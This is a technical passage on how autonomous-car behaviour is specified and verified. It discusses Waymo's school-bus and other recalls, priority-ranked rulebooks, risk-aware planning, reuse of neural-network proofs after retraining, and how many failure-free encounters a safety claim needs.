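The update could have reduced violations despite NHTSA's finding. Almost a year passed between 17 November 2025 and the query, but only about two months between the wide release of the faulty software and the update. Even if violations had fallen to half their earlier weekly rate, most would have come after the update. But the update was meant to end a specific behaviour, and any later violation shows that cars could still pass a bus, whatever the reason.

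Calculating the failure rate requires the number of times the cars met a school bus with its signals on. Up to 20 November 2025, Waymo cars in Austin averaged 1.5 violations a week. That would be one failure in 100 encounters if they met 150 such buses a week, but one in 1,000 if they met 1,500. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, with a deadline of 20 January 2026, but the public record contains no such number. The recall form lists 100% of the vehicles as having the defect because they all ran the same software, so that figure is not a failure rate.

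The number of violations also depends on how a violation is defined. NHTSA's questions also cover passing a bus that is only beginning to extend its stop arm, whereas Waymo's recall concerns buses whose lights are already flashing or whose arm is already out. Citations capture fewer violations, because someone has to record each violation and issue the citation. The period without citations since March also includes the summer holidays. By the rule of three for tests with no failures, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars commit a violation at fewer than one bus in 1,000.

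Without a violation rate, nobody outside the company can check the claim that its cars do better than people. Human drivers break this rule too. In the January case, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. But investigators looked at that bus because a Waymo car had passed it, so the case is weak evidence of how people usually behave. A comparison would need violation rates for both Waymo cars and human drivers on similar roads at similar times of day.

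Even if the violation rate were known, judging whether the cars are good enough would require an acceptable rate to compare it with. A probabilistic specification, P(the car's trace satisfies the waiting rule) ≥ p, needs a value for p. The law provides none, because every passing is a violation, however rarely it happens. A regulator can treat a pattern of violations as a safety defect, but NHTSA has not set a rate below which the pattern would be acceptable.

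### Flooded roads and closed work zones

Waymo issued two further recalls in 2026 for cars that drove on where they should have stopped or turned away. One followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty car slowed down at a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit but drove into the water. That recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business's *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). NHTSA acknowledged the other, which covered 3,871 vehicles, on 17 June in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). At least 13 construction-zone incidents had occurred, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026).

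The rule "do not enter a closed section of freeway" is as clear as the school-bus rule, but the car has to work out from signs, cones and barriers whether the section is closed. In a rule against entering flooded roads, the predicate itself is vague. A car can drive through a shallow puddle, so an engineer has to decide how deep is too deep, and the car has to estimate the depth from the surface of the water.

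In both cases, Waymo limited where its cars could drive before it had a full solution. After the flood it tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps, and it took its cars off freeways while it worked on the construction-zone problem. Albeu also reports that California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November, but this needs to be confirmed in the department's own records. All these steps shrink the operational design domain, so the cars encounter fewer situations in which a predicate could be wrong. The Austin school district had asked Waymo for a similar restriction in 2025, to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined because it believed the software updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

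## Rulebooks: ranked measures of violation that can be extended step by step

In the school-bus fault that Waymo described, two requirements conflicted and the car followed the wrong one. When every available manoeuvre breaks some requirement, a formula that joins all requirements with "and" is false for all of the manoeuvres, so it gives no guidance on which to choose. The specification also has to state which requirement the car should break, and by how much. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) propose a way to do this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, and the company used the method in its own cars.

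### Rules as measures of violation

Censi and colleagues compare outcomes, which are complete records of how the car and everyone around it moved. A rule is a violation metric, a function that assigns zero to an outcome that complies and a larger number the worse the violation.

A yes-or-no rule for a speed limit of 45 km/h would give a violation score of 1 to every outcome in which the car exceeds the limit. If the car had to speed up briefly, slowing down again would not lower its score. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time above the limit, or multiplying that time by the highest excess speed. These two measures can rank outcomes differently. Suppose a car can overtake in 4 s at 65 km/h or in 10 s at 50 km/h. The faster manoeuvre is better by time alone (4 against 10), but the slower one is better when the excess is included (50 against 80).

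For collisions with people, the suggested metric is the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. If a car can't avoid hitting someone, this rule still favours hitting them as slowly as possible. The method doesn't forbid any outcome, because in an emergency every option may be terrible and the car still has to choose one.

Engineers can write a metric by hand, derive it from a temporal-logic formula or learn it from data.

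A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with priorities. It can rank one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave their order open. The priorities determine how outcomes compare. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

Outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x does worse, it does better on a more important one. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. Two outcomes tie only if they score the same on every rule. Censi and colleagues also prove that preferences can't be circular, with x better than y, y better than z and z better than x.

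If the priorities rank all the rules in a single order, the top rule decides between outcomes, and each lower rule matters only if the outcomes tie on every rule above it. Researchers had already used this lexicographic order in minimum-violation planning, which looks for the motion that breaks a ranked list of requirements as little as possible. They typically wrote the requirements in temporal logic and measured each violation by how long it lasted. Rulebooks allow a different metric for each rule and let some priorities remain undecided. At nuTonomy, developers settled the undecided priorities until the order was complete, and a planner then searched a graph of possible motions for the best one.

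### Four ways past an obstacle

In the main example by Censi and colleagues, a car has an obstacle in its lane and four possible trajectories. On trajectory a, the car drives up to the obstacle and gets no further. On b, it squeezes past within its lane. On c, it crosses the lane boundary to leave more space, and on d it does the same with a longer detour. For simplicity, three of the four rules measure violation as either 0 or 1.

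| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blockage: the car gets past | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lane keeping: the car stays in its lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| clearance: the car keeps a minimum distance from the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| path length | shortest | second | third | longest |

Blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and their order is open.

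Trajectory a is worse than all the others because it loses on the top rule. Trajectory c is better than d because they differ only in length and c is shorter. Trajectories b and c are incomparable because b does worse on clearance, c does worse on lane keeping, and both score the same on blockage, the only rule more important than either. Trajectories b and d are incomparable for the same reason. A planner may therefore choose b or c. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a specification should leave open what its authors don't care about.

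Adding a priority between lane keeping and clearance determines the order. From best to worst, it is b, c, d, a if lane keeping ranks higher, and c, d, b, a if clearance does. In planning experiments for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, the two rulebooks produced the expected paths around a stationary vehicle, one inside the lane and one across the boundary.

In another of their experiments, changing a single priority changes which vehicle the car hits. The car is driving at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 m ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. It can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it can't avoid a crash. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path gives it more distance to slow down. If collisions that are the car's own fault rank above those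 that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving the wrong way, even though the impact is faster. Censi and colleagues say that this kind of ranking "fully captures" the concept of RSS, which seems too strong, because RSS also specifies safe distances and when to brake.

### Three operations that keep earlier preferences

A rulebook can start small and grow. Censi and colleagues define three operations for extending one:

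- Priority refinement adds a priority between rules, as in the example with the obstacle.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others.

Their theorem states that if x was strictly better than y before one of these operations, it is still strictly better afterwards. But outcomes that were tied may no longer be tied, and incomparable ones may become comparable.

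If x is strictly better than y before an engineer adds a rule at the bottom, x must do better on at least one of the old rules. That rule ranks above the new one, so x remains strictly better even if it does worse on the new rule. When an engineer instead adds a priority between existing rules, every rule that ranked above another still does, so a better score on the higher rule still makes up for a worse score on the lower one.

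The formula for merging two rules must give a higher score whenever one of the two violations rises and the other doesn't fall. A sum with positive weights does this, but the maximum doesn't. Suppose x has violations of 1 and 3 on two rules of equal rank, and y has 2 and 3. Then x is strictly better, but the maximum is 3 for both, so a less important rule could now make y better.

The theorem doesn't help in choosing the weights. In a third experiment, nuTonomy's planner had to get past a stationary vehicle and into the correct lane before a junction. Censi and colleagues merged a penalty for changing lanes close to the junction with a penalty for turning away from the direction of the lane, and the weight on turning affected which path the planner chose.

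The operations are meant to let different people work on the same specification. Censi and colleagues imagine an "international rulebook" that each region extends with local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. This example doesn't fit their theorem well, because the theorem requires a local rule to rank below every existing rule, and nobody would rank driving on the correct side below path length. The scheme works if the international rulebook contains only the most important rules and everyone adds comfort and path length last. It also works if the international rulebook already has a rule about keeping to the prescribed side and each region only specifies the side.

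In 2019, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited operational design domain. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. A company that starts driving with 15 rules therefore has to add most of the others later, to a rulebook that already has rules for comfort and path length.

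### A new safety rule near the top

A newly discovered hazard is the hardest test for this approach, because the rule against it belongs near the top of the ranking. Suppose the obstacle in the example is a parked car and lane keeping ranks above clearance, so the autonomous vehicle squeezes past on trajectory b. The company then finds that people in parked cars open their doors into the path of its vehicles. It adds the rule "stay out of reach of car doors", which only trajectory b breaks.

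If the new rule is ranked at the top, the order changes from b, c, d, a to c, d, a, b, so the best trajectory becomes the worst. The theorem doesn't apply, and the company wants this reversal. But the new order also ranks waiting behind the parked car (a) above passing it closely (b). On a street too narrow for c and d, the car would wait until the parked car left. Ranking the new rule just below blockage avoids this by giving the order c, d, b, a, but then the car still passes within reach of the doors on narrow streets.

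In an appendix, Censi and colleagues call adding rules in general "a very destructive operation". A rule added in the middle of the ranking can reverse preferences between outcomes. If the new rule isn't ranked relative to the existing ones, it can't reverse a preference by itself, but it can make outcomes that had a clear order incomparable. Merging the rules later could then rank those outcomes in either order.

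Wherever the new rule is ranked, by definition it does not affect how two outcomes compare if it gives them the same score. In the example, a, c and d all comply with the door rule, so they keep their order of c, d, a. A company can therefore search its recorded drives for situations in which the new rule gives the available trajectories different scores, and recheck only those. These situations are streets with parked cars for the door rule, but could include most of a city journey for a new rule about the distance to pedestrians.

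The three operations also do not include reversing an existing priority. If a rulebook had ranked keeping out of a school bus's way above waiting for it, the theorem would not have covered Waymo's correction.

### Comparing outcomes that are still uncertain

The 2019 rulebook compares known outcomes, but a planner has to choose before a pedestrian's behaviour is known. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends the method to this situation. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn also co-wrote the 2019 paper and helped develop the crossing analysis with confusion matrices.

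For each trajectory τ, the violation of a rule is now a random quantity, because it depends on how other people react. A risk measure ρ turns this quantity into a single number, and a threshold γ states how much risk is acceptable. The new score is

r_risk(τ) = max{ρ(violation of r under τ) − γ, 0}

Each rule can have its own risk measure. Common choices are the expected value, the worst case, value at risk and conditional value at risk (CVaR). Value at risk at 99% is the smallest number that the violation has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. CVaR at 99% is roughly the average violation in the worst 1% of cases. The new scores form an ordinary rulebook for trajectories, so preferences still can't form a cycle.

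In the paper's example, a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. There is a 0.1% probability that one of them steps into the road whatever the car does, and a 0.9% probability that one crosses if the car slows down at all, because they think it is giving way. There is a further 1% probability that one crosses only if the car brakes hard. The most important rule measures collisions by the square of the impact speed. Lane keeping comes next, followed by traffic flow and comfort in no specified order.

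| Option | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Squared impact speed | Expected collision score | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep the speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | none |
| slow down at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | traffic flow 1.77 |
| stop, braking at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | – | 0 | traffic flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
| keep the speed and move 1 m out of the lane | 0 | – | 0 | lane keeping 1 |

Slowing down gently encourages people to cross, so its expected collision score is almost eight times that of keeping the speed, even though it looks cautious. A model that treated the pedestrians' behaviour as independent of the car's would leave out this effect.

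The best option depends on the risk measure and the threshold for the collision rule. The next table assumes that the lane rule tolerates less than 1 m.

| Risk measure for collisions | Acceptable value | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| value at risk at 99.9% | 0 | keep the speed |
| expected value | 0 | stop |
| worst case | 0 | stop |
| worst case | 175 | slow down gently |

If the lane rule tolerates 1 m or more, the best option becomes moving sideways instead of stopping (or instead of slowing down, in the last row). The last row's threshold of 175 is a strange choice for a real car, because it allows the car to hit a pedestrian at 13.2 m/s (48 km/h).

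Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best in general, but proves that each choice at least has an explanation. If another trajectory has a lower risk score on some rule, the chosen one must do better on a rule that is not less important, in situations with a real chance of occurring. An engineer can name both rules when a regulator asks why the car acted as it did.

The explanation is only as good as the probabilities, which are invented in this example and would come from prediction software in a car. In the first row of the table, the chance that someone steps out regardless is 0.1%, exactly at the limit. At 0.11%, the value at risk for keeping the speed would jump from 0 to 225, and the car would stop. Changing a threshold or a risk measure changes the rule, so the 2019 theorem does not guarantee that earlier preferences still hold after such a change.

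Uncertainty also weakens a claim in the 2019 paper. Censi and colleagues suggest learning values such as the minimum clearance from local driving data, and argue that even malicious data can never compromise safety because the safety rules rank higher. This holds if the planner knows the outcome. If it doesn't, a learned clearance that is too small takes the car closer to people who may move unexpectedly, and the collision rule prevents this only if it accounts for that risk.

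### Weighted sums and strict ranking

Most driving benchmarks combine several goals in a simpler way. They multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results:

J(τ) = w₁·r₁(τ) + w₂·r₂(τ) + … + wₙ·rₙ(τ)

The car chooses the trajectory with the lowest total. In the pedestrian example, with expected values and all weights equal to 1, the totals are 0.225 for keeping its speed, 3.52 for slowing down, 27.25 for stopping and 1 for moving sideways, so the car keeps its speed. If the weight on collisions rises above about 4.4, the car moves sideways instead. The weights thus act as exchange rates, and the collision weight sets how much collision risk counts the same as one metre outside the lane.

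Under a strict ranking, any violation of a higher rule, however small, outweighs any violation of a lower one. For example, with expected values and thresholds of zero, the car brakes to a stop for every group of people on the pavement. Moving one metre sideways would be just as safe, but the car stops because lane keeping ranks above traffic flow and comfort. Thresholds above zero soften this by treating small risks as equal, so that the lower rules can decide. Above the threshold, the strict ranking still applies.

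A weighted sum can't fully reproduce a strict ranking of rules with continuous scores. However large the weight on collisions, one metre of lane deviation will outweigh a small enough difference in collision risk. A large gain in comfort may likewise outweigh a slightly higher risk to a pedestrian, and this isn't obvious from the weights. A strict ranking makes clear that comfort never outweighs a person's safety, but without thresholds the car becomes very hard to use.

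A rulebook can combine the two. Designers can use weights to merge rules of equal rank, such as those for two kinds of discomfort, while keeping safety strictly above them. They then have to decide which rules may be traded against each other.

### Planning in 50 milliseconds

A car has to find a good trajectory several times a second. Earlier planning algorithms for rulebooks need the violations to add up over time and can only use expected values. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents an algorithm that works with any risk measure, as long as a program can compute the risk of a given trajectory.

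The algorithm first completes any open priorities, so that the rules form a single line, and then works through them from the top. It divides the space of possible trajectories into boxes and computes the risk q at the centre c of each box. It assumes a known limit L on how fast the risk can change. If no trajectory in the box is further than R from the centre, the risk of every trajectory in the box lies between

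q(c) − L·R and q(c) + L·R

The algorithm discards a box if even its lower value is worse than the value of a trajectory already found, because the box then cannot contain the best trajectory. It cuts the largest remaining boxes in half and repeats the process. Once it has found a trajectory that meets the rule's threshold, it keeps every box that might contain others that do, and eventually moves on to the next rule. It can stop at any time and return the best trajectory it has found, along with a bound for each rule on how much better another trajectory could have been.

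In the main test, a simulated car driving at 15 m/s has five seconds to merge between two vehicles on a motorway. Eight numbers describe its path. The priorities, from highest to lowest, are avoiding a collision, not forcing the vehicle behind to brake hard, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The risk is the CVaR over 200 simulated situations, in which other drivers react promptly, late, weakly or not at all.

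The algorithm took 50.3 ms on average, with a budget of 50 ms, and found its final trajectory within 22 ms. This trajectory met the first three thresholds but exceeded the comfort threshold by 0.40. The initial trajectory had exceeded it by 0.60 and had also broken the braking rule.

The 50.3 ms don't include computing the risks. The algorithm used about 370 risk values per plan, and most kinds of risk value require all 200 simulated situations, so one plan could involve up to 74,000 simulated merges. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network usually replaces such simulations. The planner's assessment of rule violations would then depend on another learned component, and the bounds don't yet account for its errors.

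The limit L is estimated from random samples and then increased as a precaution, so the bounds in this test are not fully guaranteed. This matters little for the first three rules, because a trajectory that meets a rule's threshold can't be improved on under that rule. A wrong L could still cause the test to miss a more comfortable trajectory.

The thresholds are looser than the names of the rules suggest. The three-second rule allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst 10% of cases, which leaves a gap of about one second. The two other vehicles start about 5.3 seconds apart, so a car between them can't keep three seconds from both. The collision rule allows an average overlap of 1.5 cm in the worst 5% of cases. With 200 situations, a trajectory would pass even if the car overlapped another vehicle by 15 cm in only one of them.

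The test also merges the front and rear versions of the collision rule, and of the gap rule, by taking the maximum, which the 2019 theorem doesn't allow. If two trajectories are equally close to the vehicle in front, and the front violation is the larger one for both, the merged rule scores them equally even if one leaves more space behind. The choice between them then depends on comfort.

### Adjusting priorities to human judgement

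An order of priority that seems sensible may still lead to driving that people dislike. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) compared a rulebook with human judgements and then used it to test two driving programs. They collected 19 rules from earlier work, covering problems that range from collisions with pedestrians to jerky acceleration, and gave each a formula and a violation score.

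Nineteen rules can be put into more than 10³⁵ different partial orders, so Chang and colleagues sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. The default order starts with safety-critical rules and road compliance and ends with progress and comfort. Users can reorder the groups to suit the situation. For example, progress can rank above road compliance for an ambulance on duty, and rules about keeping a distance can move up if the brakes are weak. The car then has to recognise which situation it is in.

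For the comparison, Chang and colleagues used Reasonable Crowd, a public set of 92 traffic scenarios, each with several possible trajectories that people have judged in pairs. The data is unsuited to testing progress and comfort, so they could test only five of the seven rule groups. The rulebook agreed with the human preference in 80.9% of pairs, although it had not been fitted to the data. The best trained model, a random forest, reached 82.3%, a difference within the spread of the results. The median individual agreed with the group's preference only about 84% of the time, so no fixed order could be expected to agree with everyone.

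Chang and colleagues then looked for a separate order for each scenario. They kept the safety-critical rules at the top and swapped the other groups whenever this improved agreement, which rose to 85–86%. In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car. The default order favours swerving to keep more distance, but people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that rules should distinguish violations caused by the car from those caused by others, much as nuTonomy did for collisions.

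The improvement is hard to interpret, because each order was chosen to fit the judgements on one scenario. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and some orders will fit better by luck. A car in a new situation would have no such judgements to guide the choice. To use the result, developers would have to work out how to choose an order from a scenario's features, and show that the method works in scenarios they did not use to develop it.

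The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. By default, the rule about the correct side of the road requires the whole car to stay on that side. When Chang and colleagues applied the rule only to the car's centre, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 comparisons, and agreement fell from 81.0% to 79.0%.

The second part of the study tested two driving programs in a simulator, a simple planner that follows a given path and a network trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with rewards. There were 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports, each with 30 variations. Chang and colleagues combined the broken rules into one error value by giving each a weight of

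2^m, where m is the number of rules with lower priority

If the rules are ranked in a single line, breaking one always counts for more than breaking all the lower ones together. The total is then scaled so that 1 means every rule was broken.

| Scenarios | Path-following planner | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| common, only vehicles | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.124 | 0.161 |
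| near-accident, only vehicles | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The network was slightly worse in ordinary traffic and much better in near-accidents, possibly because a planner that follows a given path can't swerve. However, the error value doesn't depend on how badly a rule was broken. Touching a cyclist at walking pace adds as much as hitting one at 50 km/h, whereas the original rulebooks were designed to distinguish such cases. At least one rule was broken in 77% to 99% of the runs, but this is a poor measure of safety because minor rules count too.

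### Who should set the order

Censi and colleagues consider all priorities between groups of rules open to discussion, except that the safety of people comes first. They want national or global regulations to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate, because "it should not be up to engineers to choose these important aspects". Manufacturers would decide the rest. Wongpiromsarn suggests a similar division for uncertain outcomes, in which a regulator could write the rulebook and the designer would add a risk measure and threshold to each rule.

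The pedestrian example shows a weakness in this division. Any of the four options can rank best under the same rules in the same order, depending only on the risk measures and thresholds. A regulator who fixed the order and left these to the manufacturer would not have decided whether the car drives on, swerves or stops. To decide that, the regulation would also have to set the acceptable risk for at least the most important rules and include a way to check the probabilities the car uses.

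Learning the order from people avoids leaving it to engineers, but someone must still choose which people and what evidence to learn from. Recorded driving is a poor guide to what the law requires, as the speeding in the Munich group's motorway recordings showed. Judgements about trajectories on a screen are a better guide, because people can prefer driving that they don't practise themselves. But they favour the majority, and the person most affected by the order may be a pedestrian whose interests differ from those of the people in the car. Chang and colleagues kept the safety-critical rules at the top regardless of these judgements, so in their study, too, the designers made the most important choice before they consulted the data.

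## Retraining the network: what can be kept of a proof or a test record

A company can extend a rulebook in ways that keep earlier preferences, but no such theorem covers retraining, which can alter every parameter of a network at once. Suppose a detector misses people in work clothes, so its developers add pictures of such people and train it again. Their proofs and test results describe the old network. How much of this evidence still counts depends on what has changed since the check:

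- New weights: the network's parameters differ, but the inputs and the requirement are the same.
- A wider range of inputs: the network is the same, but the check has to cover situations that the old one left out.
- A changed requirement: the network and its inputs are the same, but different outputs count as wrong.

New weights and wider inputs often come together, because developers tend to retrain a network after the car has met something new.

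### Reusing bounds from inside the network

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, start from a property that a tool has already proved for a network f:

for all x in D: f(x) lies in the safe set

Such a proof can consist of a range for each unit in the network that contains every value the unit can take. If Sᵢ is the set of ranges after layer i, then layer 1 maps every input in D into S₁, layer 2 maps everything in S₁ into S₂, and so on until the last ranges lie within the safe set. Each step involves only one layer, so engineers can store the ranges and, after retraining, keep the steps that still hold.

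If only the inputs have changed, the old proof still holds if the first two layers send every input in the wider set into S₂, because the later steps are unaffected. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, a second-layer unit has a stored range of 0 to 12 for two inputs between −1 and 1. If the inputs can go up to 1.1, adding up the ranges gives a new maximum of 12.4, which is above the stored limit of 12. But the unit could only reach 12.4 if two first-layer units reached their maxima for the same input, which is impossible. An exact calculation gives a maximum of 6.2, so the old proof still holds.

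A Lipschitz constant ℓ can make the check even shorter. It guarantees that the output changes by at most ℓ times the change in the input. Suppose ℓ is 100, every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, and the old outputs lie between 1 and 8. The new outputs then lie between −1 and 10. If every output from −10 to 10 is safe, the proof is complete.

After retraining, the old network's Lipschitz constant no longer applies, but the stored ranges may still be useful. Engineers check separately whether each new layer maps Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁, and can divide these checks among several computers. A small change can make a check fail. In the example with inputs up to 1, two first-layer units each have a value of at most 3. The second-layer unit doubles both values, adds them and subtracts a third. If retraining raised one factor from 2 to 2.1, the upper bound calculated from the ranges would be 12.3, and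 the single-layer check would fail. Checking both layers together gives the true maximum of 6, so the stored range would still hold. Larger blocks of layers are more likely to pass, but each check takes longer.

Other proofs rely on a network abstraction, a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the abstraction's outputs also include all those of the retrained network, the old proof covers the retrained network too. If none of these conditions holds, engineers have to verify the whole network again.

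Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. Its network turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into one number, the horizontal position of the next point to steer towards. They fine-tuned the network four times and compared how long each new check took with how long the original proof took.

| Case | Wider inputs | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 37.5% |
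| 2 | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 8.5% |

The times for new weights include only the slowest of the parallel checks. In case 1, the original proof was already fast, so there was less time to save.

These proofs cover only the layers after the convolutional ones, which extract features from the image, because verification tools could not handle the whole network. D is therefore a range of feature values recorded on the track, plus a buffer. Cheng and Yan kept the convolutional layers fixed during fine-tuning. Developers who retrain those layers have to record the range again. The property is also limited, because it only requires the output to stay within a fixed set, and the chosen point could still be off the track in the current image.

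How much stored ranges help also depends on how developers trained the network. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, ran 750,000 related checks on each of several image classifiers. They stored ranges that a tool had proved safe, so any later check that fell within them needed no further work. With a fixed choice of layers, verification ran at between 0.86 and 1.91 times its normal speed. The gains were largest for some networks trained to be provably robust, while the stored ranges never matched for networks trained in the ordinary way on colour pictures. Their tool first tries 200 sample checks and does without stored ranges if they would take more time than they save. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed method.

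### Faster proofs for new weights

A verification tool can also reuse the case splits from the old proof. Many tools, including Reluplex, split a problem into cases according to whether a unit is on or off. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that keeps the tree of these cases, removes splits that helped little and starts the new proof from the remaining tree. IVAN still has to check every case for the new weights, so the result is as strong as a proof from scratch.

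On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a fresh proof on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. In these tests, the new networks differed from the old ones only by having their weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits. When Ugare and colleagues instead changed every weight at random by up to 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast. With changes of up to 10%, it was slower than a fresh proof on four of five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new network. Retraining on many new images could have a similar effect.

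Engineers can instead try to prove that the two networks behave alike. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) compares two definitions. Under ε-equivalence, the outputs differ by less than ε for every input in a set. Under Top-1 equivalence, both networks always choose the same class. In the worst case, proving either is as hard as proving a property of a single network. The paper's tool tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer. On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, with some weights removed, it was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general tool. But tracking differences doesn't help with Top-1 equivalence, the definition that fits a classifier best, so the paper proposes a weaker version that accounts for the network's confidence.

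For most retraining, developers need a guarantee that the network keeps its good behaviour while other behaviour changes. Full equivalence is also the wrong aim here, because a new detector that agreed with the old one on every image would still miss the people in work clothes.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, obtain one by doing the proof before the retraining. They look for a region T around the old weights such that

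for all weights θ′ in T: the expected error on the old task ≤ δ

Developers can then retrain on any data and move the resulting weights to the nearest point in T. If there are several old tasks, they use the region where the tasks' regions overlap. The expected error has to be estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, small colour images and text classification. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends it to networks trained by reinforcement learning, using a specification that labels actions as safe or unsafe in each state.

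The guarantee does not cover the new task. If the region T is small, the network may be unable to learn what the developers want. In the extreme case, T contains only the old weights, which satisfies the definition but permits no change. *SafeAdapt* notes that simple bounds become looser in deeper networks, which shrinks T. This makes the method hard to apply to driving networks with billions of parameters.

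### When the requirement or the model changes

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verification tool can reuse earlier results when the requirement changes. The tool stores combinations of on and off units that it has found no violating input can produce. These combinations remain impossible for violating inputs if the network is the same and neither the input range nor the set of forbidden outputs has grown. Reusing them made verification up to 1.9 times as fast in tasks such as finding the largest disturbance a network tolerates by trying smaller and smaller ones.

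The condition excludes the most common case in safety work, where a requirement becomes stricter, because a stricter requirement forbids more outputs. If the requirement becomes looser and the tool has already proved the old one, no new proof is needed.

Recorded traces are easier to reuse. A run that satisfies "the distance is always above 5 m" with a margin of 1 m also satisfies "the distance is always above 5.5 m". As long as the car's software stays the same, engineers can recheck every stored run against a new formula without driving again.

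Probabilistic models of the whole car can change too. *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains in which some states offer a choice of action. The method handles a change to a number in the model's conditions, such as how many failed pictures in a row make TaxiNet's guard abort. The program rebuilds only the states that the change affects, then starts the calculation from the choices that were best before the change. In tests on network protocols and similar systems, rebuilding was up to 12 times as fast as starting from scratch. The calculation was at best about twice as fast, and in two cases slightly slower.

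Retraining a detector usually changes the error rates but not the conditions. Forejt and colleagues leave such changes to an earlier method. For a small chain, an engineer can simply insert the new rates. *On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, by Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues, discusses both kinds of technique for systems that need repeated checks, including during operation.

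### How many clean encounters a test needs

For most driving networks the evidence is a test record and not a proof. The condition for SMIRK's false-alarm test, (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, also applies to a car that has passed n independent encounters without a failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the p at which both sides are equal, so that

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

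p ≈ 3/n

To show that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, a company needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs in n encounters, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 47,000 encounters.

A car that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate must be about 1/28 of the limit.

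The rule also applies to miles driven. The United States has roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a company's cars would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show that they have a lower rate. At two million miles a week, NHTSA's 2025 figure for Waymo's fleet, that would take almost three years.

Software rarely stays the same for that long. The Waymo release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about eight weeks, or some 16 million miles. If it had no fatal crash, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be about 19 per 100 million miles. A company can add up the miles of many releases, but the result is an average, and the latest release may be worse. Testing for more frequent events takes far less driving. For a type of crash that people have once per million miles, three million miles without one are enough to bring the upper bound down to the human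 rate, and one release can cover that distance in less than two weeks.

### Carrying a test record over to a new version

The 30,000 encounters are a sample of the old network's behaviour. The retrained network is a different function, and nothing in the derivation limits its failure rate, so the count restarts at zero. An engineer can avoid this only by limiting how often the two versions differ:

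P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the versions behave differently)

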